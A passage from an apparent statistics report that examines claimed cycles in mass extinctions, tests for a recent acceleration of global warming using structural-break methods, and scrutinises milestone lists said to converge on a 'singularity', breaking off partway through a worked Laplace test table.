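Melott and Bambach (2010), in *Nemesis Reconsidered*, went back to extinction rates. The 2004 time scale had stretched the time span that Raup and Sepkoski studied by about 3%, so their 26-million-year cycle should now last about 27 million years. Melott and Bambach looked for it in both Sepkoski's genus data and the Paleobiology Database. They combined the two spectra so that a cycle length gets a high value only if both datasets contain that cycle, with extinction peaks at about the same dates. The combined spectrum had a narrow peak at 26.8 million years.

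They calculated a probability of 2 in 100 trillion that the two databases would agree so well by accident. This agreement makes it less likely that the cycle comes from errors in one database, but it doesn't make coincidence less likely, because both databases describe the same extinctions. If these had happened at random and looked periodic by luck, both databases would show the same accidental cycle.

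A better check for coincidence is to use extinctions that played no part in the original claim. Melott and Bambach found a peak at 27 million years in Sepkoski's data from before 250 million years ago, which the 1984 study had not covered. They also tested a list of 19 mass extinctions that Bambach had published in 2006. They set one date every 27 million years, lined up with the extinction of the dinosaurs, and found that ten of the 19 extinctions fell within 3 million years of a date. Each had a 6 in 27 chance of doing so at random, so about four would be expected. After setting aside the dinosaur extinction, which had fixed the dates, they put the chance of at least nine hits out of 18 at random at 0.9%.

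Half of the ten hits come from the time span in which Raup and Sepkoski had already found the cycle. A later paper by Feng and Bailer-Jones lists 18 of these extinctions, including ten from before that span, more than 253 million years ago. Dating each of the ten to the end of its interval, as Melott and Bambach recommend, puts four within 3 million years of the timetable. Chance would produce at least that many about one time in six. (The list has a single entry for the end of the Ordovician period, about 445 million years ago, where Melott and Bambach count two extinctions. Counting both gives five hits out of 11, which chance would match about one time in 13.) Dating the extinctions to the middle of their intervals gives five hits out of ten, which chance would match one time in 20. The older extinctions therefore give the cycle some support, but too little to be convincing on their own.

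### A stated rule for choosing extinctions

Melott and Bambach repeated the analysis after the 2012 revision of the time scale, which moved many dates by a million years or more. They subtracted a straight-line trend from the extinction rates for 164 intervals in Sepkoski's catalogue and again found a cycle of 27 million years (p = 0.02). They also found a peak at 27 million years in data from the Paleobiology Database.

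The revision also helped answer Stigler and Wagner's objection that the geological calendar could create the cycle. The interval lengths showed a weak 27-million-year rhythm on the 2004 time scale, but that rhythm had almost vanished on the 2012 scale, while the cycle in the extinctions remained. The objection about autocorrelation is harder to dismiss, because the p-value of 0.02 comes from a comparison with randomly distributed data. A 27-million-year cycle lasts about eight intervals, which is long enough for red noise to produce such a peak more often than that comparison assumes.

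Melott and Bambach's choice of extinctions was more careful than the one made in 1984. They used four versions of Sepkoski's data, which differ in how they treat poorly dated genera and genera known from only one interval. An interval qualified if both its percentage of extinctions and its extinction rate per million years were higher than its neighbours' in all four versions. Each version had 37 to 40 intervals with both kinds of peak, but only 25 intervals had both in all four. They left out the six in the Cambrian, the oldest part of the record, because extinction rates were unusually volatile then.

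Of the remaining 19 extinctions, ten again fell within 3 million years of the timetable, with a p-value of 0.004. But Melott and Bambach had fitted the timetable to the fossil record, so that p-value is too low. If they had shifted the timetable to match as many extinctions as possible, chance could produce ten matches up to 17% of the time. The true p-value is between 0.004 and 0.17.

The result also depends on how strict the rule is. An interval can have up to eight peaks, two in each version of the data, and 14 intervals missed the list because they had only five to seven. Only one of them is near a date on the timetable. If five peaks had been enough, 11 of 33 extinctions would have been hits, and a match that good would occur by chance about one time in ten. Melott and Bambach found no sign that the near misses favour the same dates as the full list, although they had thought this was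 possible.

Because the rule is stated, anyone can change it and count again, which is much harder with a list that an expert drew up by judgement.

### Making a flexible model pay

In the 2009 review, Bailer-Jones made a more basic criticism of this literature, calling it "incomplete inference" to reject one null model and conclude that the data are periodic. He proposed using Bayes factors to compare the average likelihoods of several models instead.

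A periodic model can choose both the length of its cycle and the timing of its peaks. Some combination will fit almost any list of dates fairly well, but most combinations will fit badly and pull down the average. If the data really are periodic, the fit at the true settings is so good that the average stays high anyway. When one narrow peak dominates, the average is roughly

best likelihood × share of the allowed settings that fit well.

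The second term is called the Occam factor, and it is the price that a model pays for its freedom.

*Bayesian time series analysis of terrestrial impact cratering* (Bailer-Jones, 2011) tested this on simulated lists of 42 events over 250 million years. In 50 lists with no cycle, the average likelihood never favoured the periodic model by a significant margin. But in ten of those lists, at least one cycle length had a likelihood more than ten times that of the random model, so looking only at the highest peak would have produced a false discovery 20% of the time. The method also detected a real 35-million-year cycle in all 100 simulated lists that contained one, but it had much more trouble when half of the events followed a cycle and the rest were random.

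Bailer-Jones then analysed impact craters, for which other researchers had reported cycles of 13 to 50 million years. Among 42 craters from the past 250 million years, the best model was a simple trend, with fewer craters further back in time. It beat a constant rate by a factor of 167 and the periodic model by a factor of 1,500. Erosion and sediment hide old craters, which would explain the trend, although the rate of impacts may also have risen. A cycle can look good compared with a constant rate just because the constant rate is wrong. For example, in 1996 Yabushita found a 30-million-year cycle in craters that was no longer significant once the model included a trend.

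*Assessing the influence of the solar orbit on terrestrial biodiversity* (Feng and Bailer-Jones, 2013) applied the method to 18 mass extinctions. The dates were 255 times as likely under the best-fitting cycle as under a constant chance of extinction. Averaging over all cycles between 10 and 100 million years reduced this advantage about 400-fold (the Occam factor), which left the periodic model slightly worse than the constant one, with a Bayes factor of 0.62.

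BIC would have penalized the cycle far less. With 18 events, the penalty is 2.9 for each of the two extra parameters, which still leaves the cycle ahead by about 14 to one. That penalty is too small here because a slight change in the cycle's length can ruin the fit over a long record, so only a tiny share of the parameter settings fits well.

Melott and Bambach (2013), in *Do Periodicities in Extinction—with Possible Astronomical Connections—Survive a Revision*, objected that the claim was about a cycle of one particular length, and that averaging over all other lengths dilutes the evidence for it. They also objected that Feng and Bailer-Jones had used the 2004 time scale and had placed each extinction in the middle of its interval, although most extinctions seem to cluster at the end. When Melott and Bambach made the same two choices with their own data, their p-value rose from 0.02 to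 0.2.

They are right that testing a cycle length fixed in advance requires no correction for searching over many lengths. But much of the record had helped suggest this length, so it was fixed in advance only for the remaining data.

Melott and Bambach also used AIC to convert the best likelihoods from the 2013 paper into probabilities. The periodic model got 89.5%, and the runner-up among 19 models got 5.6%. This gives little support to their own 27-million-year cycle, because the best fit in the 2013 paper was at about 60 million years and AIC penalizes an adjustable cycle length even less than BIC does.

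Bayes factors depend on the range of settings one allows. When Feng and Bailer-Jones narrowed the range to 50–80 million years, the Bayes factor rose from 0.62 to 1.5, still far below the ten they required. The simulations with half-random events also suggest that the method could miss a weak cycle, such as one that only about half of mass extinctions follow. The 2013 result therefore counts more against a strong cycle than against the loose one that Melott and Bambach describe.

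### Eighty-nine events, ten clusters

Rampino, Caldeira and Zhu (2021), in *A pulse of the Earth*, widened the search to 89 geological events from the past 260 million years. These include extinctions on land and at sea, huge volcanic eruptions, ocean oxygen loss, sea-level changes and shifts in the movement of the continents. They found ten clusters, about 26.9 million years apart on average, and a spectral peak at 27.5 million years with at least 96% confidence.

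Many of the 89 events are probably connected, so they improve on samples of 12 or 19 by less than 89 independent events would. A volcanic eruption can remove oxygen from the oceans and cause extinctions on land and at sea, and each of these would add an arrow pointing the same way. For judging whether the Earth has a regular pulse, the sample is therefore closer to ten than to 89. If 89 events came in ten equal clusters at random times, the expected power would be about 9, instead of 1 for independent events. A null model that scatters the events one by one would be far too easy to beat, and a fair one would have to move whole clusters.

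The cycle wasn't a new prediction either. Rampino and Caldeira had found a 26-million-year cycle in a similar list in 1992, and their *Major episodes of geologic change* (1993) put it at 26.6 million years. But *A 32-million year cycle detected in sea-level fluctuations* (Rampino and Caldeira, 2020) used a related record of 57 dates from the Canadian Arctic and reported a 32-million-year cycle with more than 99.9% confidence. Cycles of 27.5 and 32 million years drift apart by a whole cycle in less than 200 million years, so one regular cycle can't explain both.

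When a record has only ten dates, the choice of method can still decide the result. Rampino and colleagues had found a 27.5-million-year cycle in ten extinctions of land animals over the past 300 million years. Omerbashich analysed the same dates with another spectral method and found not that cycle but cycles of less than a million years. Rampino, Caldeira and Zhu (2021), in *Reply detection of a 27.5-My cycle in extinctions of non-marine tetrapods*, answered that no two of the extinctions were less than 8 million years apart.

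### The missing star

The Nemesis hypothesis made predictions that astronomers could check, unlike the cycle itself. A star that circles the Sun every 26 million years would be, on average, about a third of the way to the nearest known star. The Sun's pull is weak at that distance, so passing stars and the Milky Way's gravity would keep disturbing the orbit. Calculations from the 1980s suggest that its period would have drifted by 15% to 30% over the past 500 million years.

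In *Nemesis Reconsidered*, Melott and Bambach found a cycle far steadier than that. The width of their spectral peak allows a variation of less than 10%. Their stronger evidence for a regular cycle therefore made a companion star, the explanation that had made the cycle famous, less plausible. NASA's WISE telescope then surveyed the whole sky in infrared light, which is well suited to finding cool, faint stars, and astronomers found no companion to the Sun.

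Timing counts against another proposed cause, the Sun's passage through the crowded central plane of the Milky Way. The Sun crossed the plane within the last million years or so, but the cycle last peaked about 11 million years ago. In their later rerun, Melott and Bambach wrote that the cause of the cycle was unknown and that no geological feature had consistently followed the same 27-million-year rhythm. The events listed by Rampino and colleagues may be a candidate, if the clusters turn out to be regular.

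Palaeontologists had not reached a consensus when Melott and Bambach reviewed the evidence in 2010, and they still disagreed in 2021, as the exchange over the ten land extinctions shows. The 62-million-year cycle has stronger statistical support, though it may be a feature of marine rocks. The evidence for a 27-million-year cycle is suggestive at best, because it weakens under small changes to the dates, the choice of extinctions or the rival models.

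A new extinction would be the cleanest test, but on Melott and Bambach's timetable the next peak is almost 18 million years away. Technology series gain new points every few months, so researchers can write down the supposed pattern, the rule for choosing events, the rival models, and what else should be true if their explanation is right before the new data arrive.

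## Has global warming sped up? Testing for a break at an unknown date

Unlike the record of mass extinctions, the global temperature record gains a new value every month. The Earth's surface has warmed by about 0.2°C per decade since the 1970s. When 2023 and 2024 each set a new heat record, climate scientists argued over whether the warming had sped up. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) could not detect a change in data up to 2023. *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, March 2026) reported a speed-up with more than 98% confidence, although it used only one more year of data. Both teams looked for a break with the same method, which economists had developed.

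### A break at a known date

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out the basic test. Suppose a law took effect in a known year, and someone wants to know whether a trend changed at that point. They fit one model to the whole series, and then a second model whose coefficients may change in that year. The second model always fits at least as well as the first, so what matters is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The test measures this with

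F = [(S₀ − S₁) / *k*] / [S₁ / (*n* − *m*)],

where S₀ is the squared error without a break, S₁ the squared error with one, *k* the number of coefficients that may change, *n* the number of points and *m* the number of coefficients in the second model. The top half is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the bottom half estimates the noise. If there is no break, F is usually around 1.

The ten invented values from the start of this report (10, 13, 14, 18, 19, 22, 28, 31, 33, 39) show how it works. A straight line leaves a squared error of 19.86, and a line that bends in year 5 leaves 7.15. Only the slope may change, and the second model has three coefficients, so

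F = (19.86 − 7.15) / (7.15 / 7) = 12.4.

With ten points, F exceeds 5.6 only 5% of the time if there is no break. In a long series, the 5% threshold falls to 3.84. The F of 12.4 has a p-value of about 1%, provided that someone chose year 5 as the break date before seeing the data.

Chow's paper also covers the case of a single new observation, where the test is whether the new point lies within the range that the old trend predicts. Beaulieu and colleagues applied this test to 2023 and found that its temperature was above the 95% range in all four records they used. But one very hot year can't show that the trend has changed, because a fluke or a level shift would look the same.

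### Letting the data choose the date

If nobody knows the date in advance, the obvious approach is to calculate F for every possible date and keep the largest. For the invented series, the values are:

| Year of the bend | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

The largest of several F values tends to be higher than a single F value, so it needs a higher threshold. If years 3 to 8 are all candidates, the 5% threshold rises from 5.6 to about 10.5, and the p-value for year 5 rises from 1% to 3.6%. If years 2 and 9 are also candidates, the p-value is about 5%, so the same data provide borderline rather than strong evidence for a break.

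The economist Donald Andrews worked out the thresholds for long series in 1993. He recalculated them with ten times as many simulations in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003). The table gives the thresholds for a change in one coefficient. Its last column shows how small an ordinary p-value must be for the best date to count as significant at the 5% level.

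| Dates searched | 5% threshold | Ordinary p-value needed |
|---|---|---|
| One date, named in advance | 3.84 | 5% |
| Middle 20% of the series | 6.40 | 1.1% |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 | 0.5% |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 0.32% |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 0.18% |

Searching even the middle fifth of the series for a break raises the threshold for a significant result by two-thirds. Searching the middle 70%, the usual choice, requires about as strict a threshold as running 16 independent tests. Analysts leave out dates near either end because a slope based on two or three points is unreliable. This makes the method poor at detecting recent breaks, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

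These thresholds do not apply directly to a short series with a trend. In *Structural Breaks* (2012), a set of econometrics lectures, Hansen explains that they assume explanatory variables without a trend, and that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples. For a model forecasting American GDP, with quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, Andrews's thresholds gave a p-value of 0.008 for a break. When Hansen simulated the test on artificial data of the same length, the p-value was 0.106. If about 200 quarters are too few for the standard thresholds, then ten or twenty points certainly are. The remedy is to simulate many series that resemble the real one but have no break, and record the largest F from each.

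### The crash of 1929

Economists learned to correct for the choice of date during a dispute over American output. The dispute was about whether output follows a fixed trend, so that the economy eventually makes up for what it loses in a recession, or a random walk, in which case the loss is permanent. Early tests had favoured the random walk. In 1989, Pierre Perron showed that the same data fitted a fixed trend if the trend was allowed to drop once, in 1929. He treated 1929 as a date known in advance.

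Economists who chose the crash as a break date already knew what had followed it. Christiano (1992), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, objected that economists choose such dates after looking at the data, so ordinary p-values overstate the evidence for a break. Christiano calculated F for one date after another in post-war output and concluded that the evidence did not justify rejecting an unbroken trend. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* (1992) makes the same point about the first oil shock, in the 1970s, which is an appealing break date because we already know that growth was slower afterwards.

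Also in 1992, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews repeated Perron's tests but let the data choose the date. Several of Perron's results were no longer significant at the higher thresholds, but the one for long-run American output still was. Even that result is open to doubt, because a depression can reduce output for years without changing its long-run path. *Is There a Trend Break in US GNP* simulated an economy in which wars and depressions have only temporary effects, and found that Zivot and Andrews's test often classified those effects as lasting breaks.

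### Why AIC and BIC are too lenient

Counting the date of a break as an extra parameter in AIC or BIC does not clearly avoid the problem, because the usual theory behind their penalties for each parameter does not apply to a break date. The statistician Robert Davies pointed out in work published in 1977 and 1987 that the date has no meaning if there is no break. All dates then fit equally well apart from noise, so a search picks whichever date happens to fit the noise best.

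AIC's penalty for a level shift is 4, with 2 for the shift's size and 2 for its date. In a long series without any break, the best date in the middle 70% of the series improves the fit by more than 4 about 30% of the time. BIC's penalty is 2 log *n*, which is 5.7 for the 17 points behind Epoch AI's finding about April 2024. It reaches Andrews's threshold of 8.68 only once the series has 77 points. Some analysts forget to count the date, which halves both penalties.

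In 2007, Nancy Zhang and David Siegmund derived a version of BIC for level shifts. Their reasoning resembles the Occam factor, the price a model pays for settings that fit badly. With more data, the share of plausible values for an ordinary parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, and this is where BIC's penalty of log *n* comes from. The date of a level shift is different. One can usually locate it to within a few points, however long the series is, so the share of plausible dates shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* and the penalty should be 2 log *n* for the date alone. With the size of the shift included, the total is

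3 log *n* + log(*n*₁/*n*) + log(*n*₂/*n*),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of points before and after the break. For a break in the middle of 17 points, this comes to 7.1 instead of 5.7, which cuts the Bayes factor in favour of the break by half. With 54 points the cut is almost fourfold.

A slope change without a jump is harder to date than a level shift, because the two lines are close together near the bend. BIC's usual penalty is therefore closer to correct for a slope change, but searching for the break date can still produce false alarms in short series. Simulation is safer for both kinds of break.

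### A step, a bend or a curve

An analyst also has to decide whether the second line must start where the first one ends, which allows only a change in slope, or may start anywhere, which also allows a jump in level. This choice makes a large difference when there are few points after the break.

Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, gives the example of Jin and Pu, who fitted two unconnected lines to the temperature data and reported that the rate of warming had doubled to 0.40°C per decade since 2011. In Hausfather's version of the data, the second line starts 0.11°C below the end of the first, as if the planet had suddenly cooled, so it must rise more steeply to reach the recent temperatures. Joining the lines reduces the recent rate from 0.41 to 0.32°C per decade. That is still well above the earlier rate of 0.18, but much of the apparent doubling came from the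 gap.

Jin and Pu also tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015 and kept the one with the greatest contrast, apparently without correcting for the search. To see how much this mattered, Hausfather simulated 5,000 temperature records with a constant warming rate of 0.20°C per decade and applied a similar procedure to each. He found a significant acceleration in 22% to 34% of them, depending on how he compared the two slopes. In one record, the rate appeared to rise from 0.19 to 0.36°C per decade, almost exactly as in the real data. Hausfather agrees with Jin and Pu that warming has sped up and objects only to their test. In 2017, Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill described the same two mistakes in claims that global warming had paused after 1998.

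Testing for a smooth acceleration doesn't involve choosing a date, so the result needs no correction for that choice. In the invented series, a curve whose pace rises steadily gives an F of 9.7 and a p-value of 1.7%. The bend in year 5 has a p-value of 1% before the correction, which makes it look like stronger evidence against a steady pace than the curve. After the correction its p-value is 3.6%, so the curve is the stronger evidence.

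A significant result from a test for a break is evidence that the rate changed, but not that it changed all at once. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that if a rate rises gradually for long enough, such a test will eventually reject a steady pace and pick a date for the break, even though no sudden change happened then. The same applies to any "turning point" found by fitting two lines to a series.

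### No surge detected by 2023

Beaulieu and colleagues accounted for these problems. They used four records of the average global surface temperature, three starting in 1850 and one in 1880. They allowed for the simplest kind of autocorrelation, in which a fixed fraction of each year's error carries over to the next, and used BIC to choose the number of breaks, counting each break's date as a parameter. With connected lines, they found one break in each record, between 1967 and 1973, when the present warming trend began, and none after that.

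They also showed that ignoring autocorrelation can produce false breaks. When they fitted unconnected lines and assumed independent errors, the British record HadCRUT appeared to have several breaks since 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. But the errors were strongly correlated, which violated the model's assumption of independence, so the extra breaks were spurious.

The team took the 54 years from 1970 to 2023 and divided the change in slope at each possible date, except the first and last 10%, by its standard error. (The square of this ratio corresponds to F.) To set the threshold, they simulated 100,000 series with steady warming and the same noise as the real record, and kept the largest ratio from each. Only 5% of these ratios were above 3.11, so that was the threshold. It would have been 2.01 if the date had been known in advance.

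In HadCRUT the largest ratio was 1.53, for a break after 2012. The estimated warming rate rose from 0.19 to 0.29°C per decade, an increase of 53%. The ratio is below both thresholds, so the increase would have failed the test even if someone had predicted the date, which would have made the correction for searching unnecessary. Eleven years of data were too few to show an increase of that size.

The test looked for both faster and slower warming. A test for faster warming alone would have had a lower threshold, but the researchers rejected it because only the recent data had suggested looking for an increase, and ten years earlier they would have been testing for a slowdown.

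### How much the test could have missed

Beaulieu and colleagues left open the possibility that warming had sped up. "If there's an acceleration in global warming, we can't statistically detect it yet," Beaulieu told UC Santa Cruz's news service. They calculated that the warming rate after 2012 would have had to increase by 107%, to 0.39°C per decade, to be statistically significant. If the date of the change had been known in advance, a 70% increase would have been enough.

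The test was even less sensitive than these figures suggest. The 107% threshold applies to the *estimated* increase, so if the true increase were exactly 107%, noise would push the estimate below the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the rate would need to rise by about 137%.

The table gives the approximate power for different true increases after 2012, based on the noise in HadCRUT. In the last column, the noise is half as large.

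| True increase in the warming rate | Date known in advance | Date searched | Date searched, half the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 5% | 41% |
| 75% | 56% | 17% | 89% |
| 100% | 81% | 41% | over 99% |
| 150% | 99% | 89% | over 99% |

(The last two columns count only detections at the correct date. Detections at neighbouring dates would add a few percentage points to the lower figures.)

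If the rate of warming had risen by half in 2013, the test would almost certainly have missed it. The negative result in 2024 was therefore good evidence against a very large acceleration but almost no evidence against a moderate one. A negative result is hard to interpret without a table like this, and many studies of short series do not provide one.

More years of data make a speed-up easier to detect, especially when the break is recent. A speed-up that began in 2015 would have to raise the warming rate by 133% to be detectable with data up to 2024. One that began in 2010 would have to raise it by 84% with data up to 2024, 58% with data up to 2030 and 39% with data up to 2040. Each new year has a large effect because it lies furthest from the break, where a small difference in slope has built up into a large difference in temperature. For a break in 2012, the standard error of the slope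 change falls from 0.065°C per decade with data up to 2023 to 0.025°C per decade with data up to 2040.

### Taking out El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun

Foster and Rahmstorf reduced the noise instead of waiting. Much of the year-to-year variation has known causes. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, raises the global temperature for a few months. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and the Sun's output varies slightly over an 11-year cycle. Scientists measure all three separately from the global temperature, so Foster and Rahmstorf could estimate their effects and subtract them.

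Foster and Rahmstorf described each month's temperature as

slow trend + volcanic effect + El Niño effect + solar effect + remaining noise.

They first estimated the slow trend with a smooth curve that averaged over about 20 years. They compared what was left with the three natural factors, allowing for a delay of some months, and subtracted the estimated effects from the data. Then they fitted a new smooth curve to the adjusted data and repeated the process until the results barely changed. The smooth curve did not force the trend to be straight or to bend at a particular time.

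They tested five records from 1970 to 2024. Like Beaulieu and colleagues, they found no significant change in the original data, even though they included 2024. In the adjusted data, a test for a smooth acceleration was significant at better than 98% confidence in all five records. A test for a bend, using significance thresholds simulated to account for the choice of date, was significant at better than 99%.

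| Record | Warming rate in 2024, smooth acceleration | Warming rate after the bend | Date of the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 0.27°C per decade | 0.36°C per decade | April 2013 |
| NOAA | 0.27 | 0.36 | February 2013 |
| HadCRUT | 0.25 | 0.34 | January 2014 |
| Berkeley Earth | 0.25 | 0.36 | February 2014 |
| ERA5 | 0.29 | 0.42 | February 2014 |

The two studies are compatible. Removing noise makes a given change easier to detect. In the table of power above, halving the noise raises the chance of detecting a 50% increase from about 5% to 41%. Getting the same benefit by adding measurements over the same years would take four times as many measurements, all with independent errors.

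An analyst can also get a desired result by trying different adjustments until one works. That charge is fairly hard to make against Foster and Rahmstorf, because they had published a similar method with the same three factors in 2011, when it showed no acceleration. The adjustment also lowers the temperature for 2024, and slightly for 2023, which makes a recent speed-up harder to find. But without those two years, the bend was significant at the 95% level in only two of the five records.

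The climate scientist Nathan Lenssen raised the main technical objection in *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026). He called the methods generally sound but pointed out that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact. Nobody knows precisely how much El Niño warmed a given year, and some natural variation remains in the adjusted data. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that they may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024.

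Estimating the trend and the natural effects in a single step addresses part of this objection, because uncertainty about one then carries over to the other. Vera-Valdés did this for El Niño and the Sun, using data up to 2025. Two tests for a smooth acceleration were significant at the 5% level in all five records, even after a correction for autocorrelation raised the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.5. Hausfather also included volcanoes and tested for a bend, and found a p-value below 0.001. Neither approach can correct for natural variation outside these three factors, such as other slow changes in the oceans.

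### The evidence by late 2026

The case for acceleration has also become stronger in the original data. When Hausfather repeated the test for a bend with temperatures up to 2025, the average of six records gave a p-value of 0.06. The individual records gave p-values from 0.02 to 0.13, with two below 0.05. The records describe the same planet and share many of the same measurements, so these are not six independent tests, and singling out the two lowest values would be another way of searching for significance.

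To find out when the acceleration became detectable, Vera-Valdés started with data from 1970 to 1990 and repeated the tests with each additional month up to the end of 2025. Because there were 432 overlapping tests, the thresholds had to be higher to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Even so, a smooth acceleration was detectable in NOAA's record by mid-2023, in NASA's by late 2023 and in ERA5 by mid-2024. It was not yet detectable in the other two. A test that also estimated the shape of the curve detected an acceleration in fewer records. The result also depends on the starting year, as one would expect if the evidence is only just strong enough.

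Other evidence makes a speed-up more plausible. Countries have cut the air pollution that used to reflect sunlight and mask part of the warming. According to figures that Foster and Rahmstorf cite, the heating effect of human activities grew by 0.4 watts per square metre in the 2000s and by 0.6 in the 2010s. Satellite and ocean measurements, which fluctuate less than surface temperatures, already showed the Earth gaining heat faster, according to an expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre in 2024. A known cause can also reduce the statistical correction needed for testing many possible dates, if it predicts when the change should begin. But pollution fell over many years, so it suggests a period rather than a particular date.

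Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, told Live Science in March 2026 that he was less sure of an acceleration than of the warming itself. *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming and the imminent breach* (2026) describes acceleration as fairly certain under plausible assumptions but warns about *data snooping*, which means forming a hypothesis and testing it on the same data. The newer studies all use almost the same temperatures, and the researchers knew what earlier studies had found. Their agreement shows that the result does not depend on one particular method, but the studies are not independent confirmations.

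Warming has probably sped up, but the date and size of the change are much less certain. A bend around 2013 and a gradual acceleration both fit the data. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) also finds an acceleration, using models that let the rate vary freely and need no break. Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the bend for estimating the current rate because it agrees better with straight lines fitted to ten years at a time. If the rates in their table continue, the two accounts will differ by about 0.1°C after ten years, roughly as much as temperatures ordinarily vary from one year to the next.

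## Lists of historical milestones that seem to converge on a date

Unlike temperature records, which cover every month, lists of historical milestones contain only the events that somebody considered important. Several writers have concluded from such lists that history is speeding up, and that the gaps between milestones will shrink to nothing around a particular date. They often call that date a *singularity*, the mathematical term for a point at which a quantity grows without limit. Most of the proposed dates fall between 2004 and 2045, so we can check some of the predictions.

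### Shrinking gaps

The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the best-known chart of this kind, "Countdown to Singularity". It appears in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The horizontal axis shows the age of each event and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

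The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), whether trends like this came from an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil answered with a second chart that combined 15 lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. It showed the same line, so Kurzweil argued that the acceleration "does not depend on my particular selection of events".

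Most of those lists came from the forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected 302 dates from 13 lists and grouped them into 28 "canonical milestones", from the early universe to the Internet. Modis assumed that all of them were about equally important, and defined importance as

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone.

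A milestone that is soon followed by another must therefore have added a lot of complexity. Modis fitted two curves to the results. On the exponential curve, milestones would be only five days apart within 25 years. On the S-shaped logistic curve, complexity had grown fastest around 1990 and milestones would now become rarer. Modis preferred the logistic curve.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Each phase was shorter than the one before by a factor of about 2.67, and the series converged in 2004. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to both lists:

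milestones per year = *C* / (*t** − *t*).

Here *t* is the current year, *t** is the date of the singularity, and *C* is a constant. For 27 of Modis's milestones, the best fit had *C* = 2.054 and *t** = 2029. For Panov's list, *t** was 2027. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.9989 for Modis's milestones and 0.9991 for Panov's.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found a simpler rule in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), where he counted backwards from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the hunting revolution came at 256, agriculture at 128, and so on down to the personal computer and the Web at half a lifetime. The gap after a milestone in year *t* is half the time left until 2040, or (2040 − *t*)/2. The rate of milestones is the reciprocal, 2/(2040 − *t*), which is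 Korotayev's hyperbola with *C* = 2 and a slightly later date.

### The predictions so far

| List | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Modis, exponential curve | Milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 | Modis saw none |
| Modis, logistic curve | Next milestone in the 2030s | Modis now dates one to 2023 |
| Panov | Convergence in 2004 | History continued |
| Korotayev's fit to Modis's list | Milestones around 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026, if the curve had continued | Modis counts one since 1995 |
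| Schmidhuber | Next radical change by 2015, convergence around 2040 | Depends on what counts as radical |

The first row comes from Modis's later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, which put the next milestone on the logistic curve at around 2033. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) contains a new list of 14 milestones, in which Modis dates the arrival of AI to 2023 and expects the next milestone around 2050. The logistic curve's prediction was closer than the exponential curve's, but it was about ten years later than Modis's own date for AI.

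Schmidhuber's prediction is harder to score because the entries are so broad. The entry for 1400, eight lifetimes before 2040, spans about 300 years and includes the Mongol Empire, Chinese ocean voyages, gunpowder, European printing, the Reformation and the beginning of the Scientific Revolution. A supporter could likewise match the 2015 prediction to the rise of deep learning in the early 2010s or to ChatGPT in 2022.

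Korotayev reads the date in the milestone lists as a sign that acceleration must end around then, and cites the history of world population as a reason. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that population had followed a hyperbola for almost two thousand years, one that reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But growth stopped following the curve in the early 1970s. A version of the formula that Korotayev gives implies 17.9 billion people in 2015, when the world had about 7.4 billion. He repeated the milestone analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025).

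Other writers took the dates more literally. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, reported that Australian, Russian and American researchers had independently calculated a turning point near the middle of the 21st century. Korotayev checked this and found that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, had not calculated a date at all. Kurzweil had not calculated one either, at least not by fitting a curve, and Panov's calculation gave 2004.

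### The Laplace test

Reliability engineers often need to know whether a machine is breaking down more and more frequently. A standard way to find out is the Laplace test, which works for any event series. Suppose *n* events occur during a period of length *T*. If the rate is constant, each event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, so the average event time should be close to the middle, *T*/2. A single random time has a standard deviation of *T*/√12, and the average of *n* of them has one of *T*/√(12*n*). The test measures how far the average lies from the middle in these units:

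U = (mean event time − *T*/2) / (*T* √(1/(12*n*))).

If the rate is constant, U lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. A value above 1.96 means the events cluster towards the end.

Modis's 2026 list is short enough to work through. For each milestone, the last column shows the share of the time from then until today that passed before the next milestone.

| Milestone | Years before 2026 | Share that passed before the next |
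|---|---|---|
| Control of fire | 700,026 | 57% |
| *Homo sapiens*, language | 300,026 | 67% |
| Burial of the dead | 100,026 | 60% |
| Rock art | 40,026 | 75% |
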